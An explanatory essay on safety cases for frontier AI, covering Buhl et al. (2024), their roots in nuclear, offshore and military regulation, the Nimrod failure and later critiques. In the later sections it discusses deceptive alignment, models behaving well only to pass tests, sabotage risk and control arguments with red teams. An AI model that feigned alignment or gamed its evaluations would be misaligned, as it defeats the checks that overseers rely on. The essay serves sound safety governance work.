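# "Safety cases for frontier AI" (Buhl et al., 2024) and the import of safety cases from other industries

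## What a safety case is and what the paper proposed

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Companies that run nuclear power stations, offshore oil platforms and railways have written them for decades, and developers of self-driving cars started more recently. In October 2024, five researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed in "Safety cases for frontier AI" that developers of frontier AI should write them too. Frontier AI here means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence.

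*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made the fairly modest central claim that safety cases would be a worthwhile tool for the highest-risk systems, whether companies adopt them voluntarily or governments require them. Its more demanding advice to developers was to write safety cases for their next generation of systems, partly to learn how, and to promise not to deploy later generations until a case had passed internal review.

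Joshua Clymer and colleagues had already proposed safety cases for advanced AI earlier in 2024, and Buhl and her co-authors pointed to interest in the idea at the UK's AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique from a safety-engineering perspective, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) treat the Clymer and Buhl papers as early research in the area.

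The proposal covers only frontier systems, although Buhl et al. think that biological design tools and other narrow but dangerous systems might also merit safety cases. It is limited to catastrophic risks, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order. The legal setting is the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The main example is the decision to deploy a system, meaning to release it to users or apply it to real tasks, rather than the earlier decision to start training it.

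That last limit matters because in established industries the safety case begins with the design and continues until the plant is dismantled. Buhl and colleagues recommend sketching the case during development and updating it after release, but they describe these steps only in outline. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases in general infer safety from tests at release that found no problems, whereas an aerospace engineer would point to the design decisions that made an engine safe.

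### Objectives, arguments, evidence and scope

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, found different definitions of "safety case" in wide use and reserved the term for an argument for why a system is safe. Buhl and colleagues define it similarly, borrowing their definition from a 2007 UK Ministry of Defence standard, and divide a safety case into four components. They illustrate these with an invented trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free online account can use.

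An objective is the requirement a system must meet to count as "safe enough". For the invented system, the probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) a year. Other industries often divide risk into three bands. Risk in the top band is unacceptable, risk in the middle band requires the operator to take every reasonable measure to reduce it, and risk in the bottom band needs no further action. An objective can also be a comparison, such as showing that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver. Regulators usually set the objectives, but if a developer chooses its own, the reviewers have to judge that choice too. "Safety cases for frontier AI" suggests that early AI cases might have to make do with qualitative objectives or proxies such as capability thresholds, which are the levels of dangerous ability at which a company's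 own policy calls for stronger safeguards.

The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. In the example, the argument is roughly that the system could cause a catastrophe only if it had certain dangerous abilities, that experts have drawn a red line for each, and that tests show the system falls short of every line, so the risk is acceptable. A reviewer has to check both whether the smaller claims imply the objective and whether the evidence supports each of them. Flawless tests of three abilities prove little if a fourth, unlisted ability would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

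Evidence is the observable facts that support the claims. It can include tests, mathematical models, formal proofs and expert judgement. For the invented system, the developer would supply evidence including a record of how experts chose the red lines, the test results with the script that produced them, reports from outside red-teamers (people who try to make a system misbehave), and a forecast of how far later enhancements might raise the system's abilities. Reviewers should verify some of this evidence themselves, for instance by rerunning some of the tests.

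ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, divides a safety case slightly differently, into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim might be that the fuel in a reactor keeps its radioactive products contained during normal operation and foreseeable faults. The argument is the reasoning that connects this claim to evidence from calculations, experiments and operating records. ONR does not insist on these labels, and tells inspectors to ask whether logical argument and evidence demonstrate safety, however the operator presents them.

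A safety case's scope covers the system, how people will use it and the assumptions the rest of the case depends on. In the paper's invented example, the scope includes the system's training, its safeguards and an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. It also includes a margin for improvement, which covers the gains from a year of better prompting and added software tools, plus some further training. Once improvements have used up that margin, the developer must prepare a new case. Buhl and colleagues do not offer the example as an adequate safety case, even for near-term systems.

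### Where the burden of proof lies

All four components rest on the presumption that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. An inconclusive test or an unexamined danger therefore counts against deployment.

British workplace law has a weaker version of this rule. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into the destruction of the Piper Alpha oil platform, cites a House of Lords ruling on it in *The Development of Safety Legislation* (1996). Under that ruling, once a claimant proves that a workplace was not safe, the employer has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. Whoever writes a safety case has the burden of proof from the start, before anyone has been hurt.

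The presumption and the demand for an argument distinguish a safety case from several similar documents, such as a checklist of good practice. A manufacturer that follows a checklist can often prove little more than that it did so. According to John Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the documents a manufacturer produces under a standard are evidence, and regulation generally supplies the claims. The people who wrote the standard made the argument connecting the two, usually without recording it. They reasoned once for a whole class of systems, which works best when new systems resemble earlier ones.

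Test results also lack the argument, since nobody can tell from a score alone whether a risk is acceptable. System cards, the documents that AI companies publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards, come closer. Buhl and colleagues think that system cards arguably contain safety arguments already, but only implicitly, and they suggest that early safety cases could simply write those arguments out. Otherwise, a reader has to reconstruct the steps from "the model scored this much" to "the model is safe enough to release", and cannot know which of those steps the company would defend.

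### Why following a framework is not enough

A safety framework is a developer's company-wide policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from all its frontier systems, while a safety case concerns one system. When the paper appeared, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the smaller developer Magic had published frameworks, and 16 companies had promised to do so.

Suppose a framework permits the release of any system below a certain threshold of ability in biological weapons work, and careful tests put a new system below it. The developer can truthfully report that it followed its framework, but this shows that the system is safe enough only if systems below the threshold pose no unacceptable risk. The threshold may be too high, the framework may omit some other danger, or the tests may have missed abilities that users will later discover. Buhl and colleagues therefore hold that a safety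 case must justify the framework itself, including its thresholds, as well as show that the developer complied with it.

Buhl et al. see safety cases and company safety frameworks as complementary. A framework written years in advance cannot specify every safeguard for a system that nobody yet understands. Safety cases let a company commit to an outcome instead, such as safeguards sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk, and then argue that each system meets it. Buhl et al. acknowledge that a good framework should already contain its own justification, but writing a safety case prompts the company to supply one.

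### From fixed rules to safety cases

Safety law once consisted largely of specific remedies for specific accidents. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later, as Cullen recounts, new legislation required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. Britain took a different approach after two chemical disasters in the 1970s, an explosion that killed 28 people at Flixborough in England in 1974 and a toxic release at Seveso in Italy in 1976. Regulations of 1984 required manufacturers that used certain dangerous substances to prepare a safety case, identifying their major hazards and showing that they had adequate controls. Cullen explains that companies have to look for hazards systematically because major accidents often come from several factors coinciding and seldom happen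 the same way twice.

Buhl and colleagues give a similar general history, in which accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s led critics to doubt that fixed design rules made developers examine the safety of their systems thoroughly. Accidents were not the only reason for the move away from detailed rules. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens found that British workplace law had grown too large, with 30 Acts and 500 sets of regulations, and recommended replacing much of the detail with broad goals. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) points out that this review was planned, not a reaction to a disaster.

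Nuclear power adopted safety cases first. Feakins and colleagues date their formal introduction in the British nuclear industry to 1965. Offshore oil adopted them later, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 men in 1988. Thompson and Taylor (2018) note in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* that the first of the 106 recommendations from Cullen's inquiry into the disaster was a safety case for each installation. Offshore regulations followed in 1992 and rail regulations in 1994. The UK Ministry of Defence came to require safety cases for all the equipment it acquires, though the loss of a Nimrod aircraft in 2006 showed how badly a safety case could fail. Waymo, which runs driverless cars, set out its own approach to safety cases in 2023.

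Safety cases have varied in legal force. Buhl and colleagues write that in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail a regulator must approve the case before granting a licence. But Cullen described an exception in 1996: the regulator of the onshore chemical industry could demand improvements until it was satisfied, but did not formally approve the case. Offshore and on the railways, the regulator had to accept the case before work could lawfully begin, and an operator that then departed from its own stated procedures risked prosecution. A government that wanted safety cases for AI would have to choose between arrangements like these or adopt something weaker, such as one option in the paper, a duty to submit a case to a regulator with no power to block deployment.

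### Who writes, who reviews and who decides

Buhl and colleagues describe a three-stage process. The developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker uses it to decide whether to go ahead. Within an AI company, these roles could fall to a dedicated safety case team, an internal review team and senior management. Under regulation, one public body may both review the case and decide.

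British nuclear power has a mature version of this division of labour. The company that holds the site licence owns the case and remains legally responsible for it, even if contractors help write it. The company also carries out the first review. ONR's *LC 14*, an inspection guide to the licence condition on safety cases, calls for peer review and, where the stakes are high enough, an assessment by people independent of both the case's writers and the plant's operators. The most significant cases also go to a Nuclear Safety Committee for advice. Managers of appropriate rank must approve the documents before the activity starts. The depth of review depends on the potential hazard if the work goes wrong, not on the estimated risk, so a company cannot get a lighter review by estimating the risk optimistically.

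The regulator also makes its own judgement at several stages. According to ONR's *Licensing of new reactors*, an applicant for a site licence needs a suitable site, an understanding of the hazards and a schedule of submissions leading to a pre-construction safety case. It must also satisfy ONR that it can manage safety. The licence does not allow nuclear construction to begin, which requires separate permission. Sizewell C, a two-reactor project in Suffolk, received its licence on those terms in May 2024. ONR had withheld the licence in 2022 over the shareholders' agreement and the ownership of the land, so a licensing body considers more than whether the technical argument is sound (ONR, 2024). Further safety cases cover commissioning, operation and decommissioning, and the operator normally carries out a full review every ten years.

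### Five conditions for a safety case

The paper's definition and its three stages yield a test for any document that a company puts forward as a safety case:

1. It makes a claim about outcomes, namely that the risk from the system is acceptable. Proof that the developer ran the right tests or met a standard can support this claim but cannot replace it.
2. The developer carries the burden of proof. Where the evidence runs out, the system has not passed.
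3. The argument is explicit, so that a critic can attack any step between the evidence and the conclusion.
4. The scope is stated: which system, in what use, under which assumptions, and what changes would call for a new case.
5. Somebody other than the authors reviews the case before the decision that depends on it.

Review is the only condition that concerns what people do with the document rather than what it contains. Under the paper's wording, an unreviewed case would still be a safety case. Reviewers may work for the developer if they did not write the case. But a review done after a system's release cannot inform the decision to release it.

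## Why import safety cases, and the objections

Buhl and colleagues give three main reasons for bringing safety cases to AI. First, writing down the safety argument exposes gaps in a developer's reasoning. Second, safety cases prescribe no particular tests, so the method stays usable as the technology changes. Third, developers know the most about their systems, so they should be the ones to show that those systems are safe. All three reasons rely on the record of safety cases in other industries, and critics from both safety engineering and AI safety research have disputed them.

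### Does writing the argument down expose gaps?

A developer that has to explain in a safety case why its tests are sufficient may notice that they are not. If users find a way around a safeguard after release, the developer can look up which claims depended on it. People who disagree about a system can identify the step in the argument they reject, and senior managers who have never worked with the system learn why a given test score matters.

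Anthropic's first attempt at a misalignment safety case offers some evidence for this. In 2025 the company wrote about 60 pages arguing that its model Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that in doing this work, Anthropic found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, although it mattered to two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe under study. This is the kind of discovery Buhl and colleagues predict, but the evidence is one company's account of its own work.

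Leveson objects that the same exercise can hide gaps. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to ignore the rest. She also objects that companies write the case after they have finished the design and treat it as paperwork. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists this confirmation bias and the other two faults together. Leveson has also suggested that regulators who read such arguments absorb the developer's outlook when they should be acting as adversaries. In a 2014 mailing list discussion among safety engineers, Peter Ladkin asked why, if the bias is so serious, it does not plague the engineers who approve designs on behalf of the US aviation regulator. Another contributor thought it was common to every regulatory framework. At most, these replies show that other forms of regulation have the problem too.

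Hawkins offers a better reply by changing how people write the case. In his method, writers treat "this system is adequately safe" as a proposition to test. They build the argument one level at a time, and after each level they look for reasons it might be wrong and deal with them before continuing. Independent reviewers then examine the result. The method also separates arguments about the hazards from arguments about how far to trust the evidence, because mixing them produces long documents in which the main danger is hard to find. Hawkins demonstrates the method on a simplified insulin pump, which makes the steps clear but cannot show whether they reduce bias.

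### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case completed in 2005 concluded that the Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft was safe. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no automatic fire suppression.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009) sets out the findings of the inquiry, which was led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave found it full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he added that the manufacturer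 had written the case without involving the crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base, few of whom knew it existed. About 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with.

He found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote long documents that gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked the process rather than the substance. Lord Cullen had heard a similar complaint about railway safety cases in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove crash, where one witness said that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate.

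MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites Haddon-Cave's Nimrod review as finding that safety cases were a major contributor to the accident. This leaves out the other half of his conclusion, that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss, and he still calls safety cases "invaluable". He recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them but make them shorter, write them in-house with front-line staff, and rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

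The Nimrod safety case is therefore evidence against bad safety cases rather than against the method, though some of its faults could easily recur in AI. AI companies are unlikely to outsource the whole safety case. But if earlier models have caused no disaster, people could assume the next one is safe anyway, as they did with the Nimrod. Buhl and colleagues also suggest templates to cut the cost of documentation. Haddon-Cave complained of military safety cases that followed a repetitive, mechanical format, so writers would need to be willing to depart from the templates.

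### Flexibility and the burden on developers

The second reason is flexibility, which matters because the argument for safety will have to change as systems become more capable. A developer can defend a weak system by using tests to show what it cannot do. For a stronger one, the developer would have to argue from safeguards or from the system's own reliability. A law that required only a list of ability tests would then be inadequate, while a duty to show acceptable risk would still apply.

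An open-ended duty, however, gives a reviewer little to measure against. Experts already disagree about how much assurance existing tests provide, and Buhl and colleagues expect the disagreement to grow. A developer can also choose whichever method its system passes. Buhl and colleagues reply that regulators who do not know which tests are adequate cannot write adequate rules either, and that a bad rule may stay in force for years. This is a good reason not to fix the tests in law too early, but somebody still has to decide how much assurance is enough.

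The third reason is that developers have more expertise and earlier information than any regulator, including practical knowledge that is hard to pass on. But this advantage also makes it easier for an AI company to hide unfavourable evidence or avoid looking for it. Putting the burden of proof on the developer is meant to address this, since missing evidence then counts against the company, but it works only if reviewers can tell what is missing. Buhl and colleagues therefore want reviewers to have access to the model and powers to demand information. They also suggest that a third party could write an opposing "risk case".

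Feakins and colleagues criticise the same suggestion in earlier work by Joshua Clymer and colleagues. They object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were designed to replace safety cases, not accompany them. But Haddon-Cave's "Risk Case" was a new name for the safety case itself, whereas the AI proposal is for someone else to critique the safety case. The ministry's decision is therefore weak evidence of whether such a critique would help.

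### Safety cases compared with specific rules

A regulator could instead tell developers exactly which tests to run and which safeguards to install. Buhl and colleagues compare the two approaches on nine points:

| Point of comparison | Specific rules | Safety cases | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Hard to write well and slow to update | Developers can change methods as systems change | Safety cases |
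| Innovation | Little reason to do more than the rule requires | Room for better methods, which the regulator must then judge | Safety cases |
| Responsibility | The regulator must identify adequate practices | The developer must identify them | Safety cases |
| Transparency | Usually public, short and clear | Possibly secret, long and technical | Rules |
| Consistency | Fairly objective checks | Much depends on the regulator's judgement | Rules |
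| Cost to developers | Often lower, with more legal certainty | Often higher | Rules |
| Gaming | Developers can exploit loopholes | A weak case may pass a subjective review | Either |
| Regulatory capture | Lobbyists can influence the drafting | Reviewers have more room for favours and may come to rely on industry's expertise | Either |
| Cost to regulators | Expensive to write, cheap to check | Possibly cheaper to set up, expensive to review | Either |

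No approach is best in general, so Buhl and colleagues ask under what conditions safety cases are preferable and whether those conditions hold for frontier AI. They think adequate rules are likely hard to specify, because the systems are new, varied and poorly understood, and that developers likely know much more than regulators. They call high risk only "possible", since experts disagree about it, but say it is difficult to rule out for future systems. They think a safety case requirement would likely cover few developers, and they expect those developers to be able to afford it. Safety cases are also more attractive where rules are hard to change once made, which depends on the legislature as much as on the technology.

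The claim that there are few developers still holds for the most capable models. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, come from Chinese developers only some months behind. A requirement that applies only to the most capable systems would cover a handful of companies, while one that applies to every system above a fixed level of danger would soon cover many more, some of them outside the American, British and European jurisdictions that Buhl and colleagues consider.

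The leading companies can afford the work, but time is a bigger problem than money. Bowman says that Anthropic's first attempt took about six months and required information from hundreds of people. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, and the document followed in the autumn. Much of the time went on finding out who would notice if the model misbehaved, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases add substantial risk-management costs only for companies that do not already manage risk to a high standard. On that view, Anthropic spent some of the six months learning things it needed to know anyway. Bowman expects later versions to take less time.

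Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could write specific rules for risks they understand well, or require particular safeguards, instead of relying on safety cases for everything. As frontier AI advances, regulators could also use safety cases to identify practices that work and turn them into rules for later systems of similar ability. Developers a few months behind could then follow those rules without writing a full safety case of their own.

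Feakins and colleagues object to a similar idea in the work of Clymer and colleagues. They argue that safety cases are documents that change with the system, and that turning them into fixed standards defeats their purpose. The objection is weaker against a plan that keeps safety cases for frontier systems and applies rules only to systems behind the frontier. Feakins and colleagues themselves want industry standards for AI hazards and cite ISO 26262, the standard for safety in car electronics, as a model. The main danger is that a regulator wrongly assumes a newer system resembles its predecessors and applies the old rules to it.

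### The evidence that safety cases work

The appeal to other industries is less persuasive because nobody has shown that safety cases made those industries safer. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, all supporters of the method, call the evidence for its value "poor". In their view, reports of large projects that used safety cases successfully are little more than detailed anecdotes, and the projects differ too much to compare.

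The main study of safety cases' effectiveness is a 2017 review by Rinehart and colleagues. It extracted seven claims, including that safety cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, allocate responsibility better and offer an efficient route to certification. Buhl and colleagues cite this review to support their statement that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. But Habli and colleagues explain that its results come entirely from published literature, little of it systematic, and from interviews in which practitioners described their own work. Experienced practitioners may be right that safety cases are valuable, but they are poorly placed to know what would have happened without them.

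Habli and colleagues add that safety cases must have some effect, because they at least use money that could have paid for other safety work. It is therefore more useful to compare safety cases with an alternative, such as a strict and detailed standard for one industry. Habli and colleagues admit that the difference is very hard to measure for any safety method. Accidents are rare, and no company will run an expensive project twice to compare two ways of assuring its safety.

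The widespread use of safety cases in other industries shows that large organisations can produce them and regulators can use them, but it reveals very little about how many accidents they prevent. This limited evidence is a reason to try safety cases for AI cautiously and study the results. It would be a reason to reject them only if another method had better evidence behind it, and Habli and colleagues know of no method that has settled the question of its effectiveness.

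They also take seriously the criticism that safety cases invite confirmation bias. But they say the complaint that companies write safety cases only at the end of development rests on a false premise. They may be right about nuclear power, but Habli has since concluded, with Feakins and Morgan, that the complaint is largely true of AI.

### What safety engineers think AI safety cases lack

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and reputation of safety cases without enough of the engineering. They reconstruct the argument for importing safety cases roughly as follows: hazardous industries use safety cases, those industries have techniques that transfer to AI, and so AI developers should use safety cases. If none of the techniques transfers, the argument fails. This objection goes slightly too far, since a company could benefit from writing its reasoning down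 even if it borrowed nothing else. But the objection does undercut any appeal to the record of nuclear power or aviation.

Most of the omissions that Feakins and colleagues identify concern the period before release, when developers decide what to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. A safety case should record such decisions and the reasons for them, and also cover how the organisation works. Feakins and colleagues criticise researchers at the UK AI Security Institute for implying that arguments about organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. They think it more plausible that these arguments matter more for powerful systems, because people who cannot see inside such a system depend more on the care of those who run it.

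They also lack a systematic analysis of hazards. In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Engineers list the hazards first and then assess the risk from each. AI safety cases often start instead from a threshold for catastrophe, such as billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a subtly wrong training goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions in damage, and who decides.

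The next step is to reduce the risk. Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they cannot, they make the harm less likely or less severe, record the remaining risk, and have a named person or body either accept it or pay for further measures. Feakins and colleagues sketch this process for a model that might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data is too large for the developer to remove all the relevant knowledge, so the developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. This method is imperfect, so the developer adds training in which the model reasons about safety rules before it answers. Someone must then decide whether to accept the side effects, such as a model more inclined to flatter its users.

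British safety law requires operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, so they may leave out a safety measure if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this test helps with catastrophic AI risk, where even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to make the severity infinite. It is hard to see how, because if the possible loss has no limit, no cost is disproportionate to reducing the risk, and operators could never stop adding measures. A regulator would still need to set a tolerable probability.

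The worked safety case uses one diagram to cover the dangers of weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it, the argument for each danger is divided into controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and each control needs its own evidence. This evidence comes from published research, including work on filtering dangerous material out of training data and on classifiers that block attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

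The diagram shows where a case based only on tests before release would have holes, but not that a developer could fill them. A paper showing that a technique worked on one model is not evidence that it worked on the model in question. Buhl et al. present the case as a basic illustration covering two of many possible hazards, and concede that deceptive alignment is the less well-defined of the two. The case's top claim also has the form that worried Haddon-Cave, who warned that diagrams built to prove a system safe can become self-fulfilling. He agreed with two York safety specialists that a case should argue that the risks are controlled.

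Almost all of this critique is advice on how to make a safety case properly. Buhl and colleagues already recommend starting the case during development, and their proposal allows a company to keep a list of hazards or name someone to accept the remaining risk.

### Would a failed safety case stop anyone?

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects, as Leveson does, that asking researchers to argue for a model's safety will distort their thinking. Better engineering would not remove this objection. Greenblatt expects the distortion to be worse in AI because a company that failed to produce a good safety case would very likely go ahead anyway, so its staff would be under pressure to write something reassuring about a decision already made.

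He would rather have companies publish risk reports that gather the important evidence for and against danger. The reports would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and the risks that nobody can rule out. They would not need to include a conclusion about the level of risk. People with no financial stake in the company would review the reports and comment publicly, including on anything the company had removed before publication.

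Greenblatt himself raises the main argument against this. Evidence will be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for it, so it may seem fine to continue if the test is whether anyone has found compelling evidence of danger. A company's failure to show that its system is safe would seem more like a reason to pause. He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he doubts that a missing or poor safety case would alarm people enough for them to act. He also thinks employees are more likely to look for danger if their task is to report it.

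Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already gathers evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is therefore criticising the AI version. They also say he considers safety cases not useful, which overstates his position. He thinks developers should plausibly write a safety case and include it in the risk report, where others can criticise it. The two sides therefore differ little in practice on what developers should write. Feakins and colleagues do not address his prediction about what companies will do when the safety argument fails.

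That prediction is most damaging to voluntary safety cases. If Greenblatt is right, a company that has promised to wait for a reviewed case may break the promise or approve a weak one. A regulator that could refuse permission would change the incentives, because a bad argument could then delay the company's release, but the regulator would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad argument.

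## What an AI safety case must show, and the unsolved problems

"Safety cases for frontier AI" gives a hypothetical example in which the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below 10⁻⁷. Without the argument about red lines, a developer would have to watch for disasters caused by the model for millions of years to show that it meets this limit.

Let p be the chance of a catastrophe in one year of operation, and assume that the years are independent. The chance of n years in a row without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below a given value, an observer needs a catastrophe-free run that would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if p were that high. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a p of 10⁻⁷, that is about 30 million system-years without a catastrophe, or 30,000 years for a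 thousand systems running in parallel.

Almost all the confidence therefore has to come from the argument, which must itself be extremely reliable. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the experts left a dangerous ability off their list. The model then meets its objective only if the probability that such an omission leads to catastrophe is below 10⁻⁵ a year. Even at that level, omissions alone would use up the whole allowance, leaving none for the added risk from misplaced red lines and faulty tests. Nobody knows how to estimate these probabilities reliably.

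The example's margin for later improvements also adds doubt because it is a forecast. One unexpectedly good piece of scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) could use up the margin early without the developer noticing.

### Four types of argument

Red lines are one way to argue for safety. Buhl and colleagues take four types of argument from the earlier paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues:

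- **Inability:** the system could not cause the harm even without safeguards.
- **Control:** the system could not cause the harm with its safeguards in place.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause the harm but reliably does not.
- **Deference:** other AI systems have verified that the system will not cause the harm.

A safety case can combine different kinds of argument. In its pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) claimed both that its model was weak at deception on complex tasks (an inability argument) and that the model had no consistent dangerous goals (a trustworthiness argument). The company added that it was not highly confident in its efforts to draw out the model's full abilities.

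Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on inability arguments, because developers already test for dangerous abilities. But companies are trying to make their systems more capable, and an inability argument no longer holds once a system crosses a red line. The developer must then use one of the other three types of argument, for which Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods in 2024. Mistakes can also do more harm by then, because the system is more dangerous.

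Trustworthiness is particularly hard to show from behaviour, because a system might behave well just to pass its tests. Buhl and colleagues suggest looking for evidence inside the model or in its training process, but concede that even developers don't yet understand their systems well enough to do this. Deference relies on other systems to do the verifying, so someone has to show that those systems are trustworthy.

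### An inability argument for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) works out one inability argument in much more detail. Developers fill in the template with evidence about their own models. Its main claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It sets no numerical objective because Goemans and colleagues think that nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a probability of harm, and that a number would suggest more rigour than exists.

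The developer first chooses "risk models", each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer focuses on the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model too weak for these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.

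The developer next chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden information. It needs evidence from experts or experiments that these tasks track real skill. It then tests the model, either automatically or by measuring how much the model helps people. The results must show that the model does not raise an attacker to the next level of skill.

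Goemans and colleagues state the assumptions behind each step as separate claims, for example that the tasks represent real conditions. They also record "defeaters", reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence for it. The step from easy attacks to hard ones looks especially vulnerable, since AI models sometimes fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard.

Nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, so the developer instead promises to monitor the model after release, revise the safety case if something new turns up, and respond effectively. This is sensible, but it is no longer an inability argument. It also works badly for a model that anyone can download because, as Goemans and colleagues point out, the developer cannot take it offline.

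By mid-2025, the template would have been hard to complete for a leading model. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's technical report on the model family, states that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of 12 cyber challenges set at the level of an experienced professional. The model had not reached the company's threshold for significantly assisting high-impact attacks, but it had passed the early warning level, and the company thought a revised version might reach the threshold within months.

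The leading models of December 2026 are far more capable, and a claim that they could not raise a novice to apprentice level would no longer be credible. Developers can still make inability arguments for small models, or for specific tasks at which a strong model fails by a wide margin. For general claims about cyberattacks by the strongest models, they now need to argue from safeguards or the model's own reliability.

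### Five unsolved problems

Buhl and colleagues list five problems, two technical and three institutional, and warn that using safety cases may be inadvisable if nobody addresses them. They do not think that all five have to be solved first:

| Problem | What is missing | Does it have to come first? |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology | Established methods, and agreement on how strong a case must be | Not before writing safety cases, but before relying on them |
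| Safeguards for dangerous systems | Reliable ways to make very capable systems safe, since users have easily got around existing safeguards | Not before using safety cases, but before deploying such systems |
| Review structure | Separate roles for writing and challenging a case; for regulators, a body that can keep secrets and is itself open to appeal or audit | No |
| Reviewer capacity | Reviewers with expertise, time, access to the model and powers to demand information | No, but decision-makers should be wary of leaning on safety cases until it exists |
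| Third parties | Outside organisations that can supply evidence, check parts of a case or review all of it | No |

Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer, so if nobody can write an adequate case that safeguards make a dangerous system safe enough, the developer should not deploy it. Preventing such deployments is part of a safety case's purpose. Companies face a trade-off in choosing internal reviewers. A safety team knows the models well but is less independent than, say, an ethics board, whose members have less time and practical experience. Buhl and colleagues suggest that review bodies could start by giving advice and later gain the power to make decisions.

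Buhl and colleagues want developers to start writing safety cases now, because practice will improve the methods, and to make later releases conditional on these safety cases. But they also tell decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust, so a company that followed all this advice would make its releases depend on a document it had good reason not to trust.

The advice is consistent if an early safety case can serve only as a reason to stop a release. An obvious gap in the argument is a good reason to wait, even when nobody knows what a perfect argument would look like. Passing review should count for much less, and managers would need other grounds for going ahead. Managers under commercial pressure probably would not treat a successful review this way. The Nimrod disaster showed that people do not always read a reassuring document sceptically.

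The plan also depended on timing. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues thought it plausible that existing tests were adequate for the systems of the day, so companies could practise while a bad safety case would do little damage. Inability arguments already fail for some serious dangers, so companies have had perhaps two years of this low-risk practice.

### Research at the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had begun its own research on safety cases by August 2024, two months before Buhl et al. appeared. Its *Safety cases at AISI* set out a plan to write "sketches", partial safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. The sketches would focus on loss of control and on highly autonomous systems. The institute began joint projects with two frontier developers and several research groups, including Redwood Research on control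 and Apollo Research on tests that examine a model's internals.

The institute wanted the sketches to be specific, even where this meant guessing, because it is easier to find holes in a detailed argument. For instance, a control argument might cite a red team's failure to break the safeguards. The team may have failed because of its own limits, so a reader would need to know whether it could keep trying new ways to manipulate the model, and whether its members were skilled and had a good reason to succeed.

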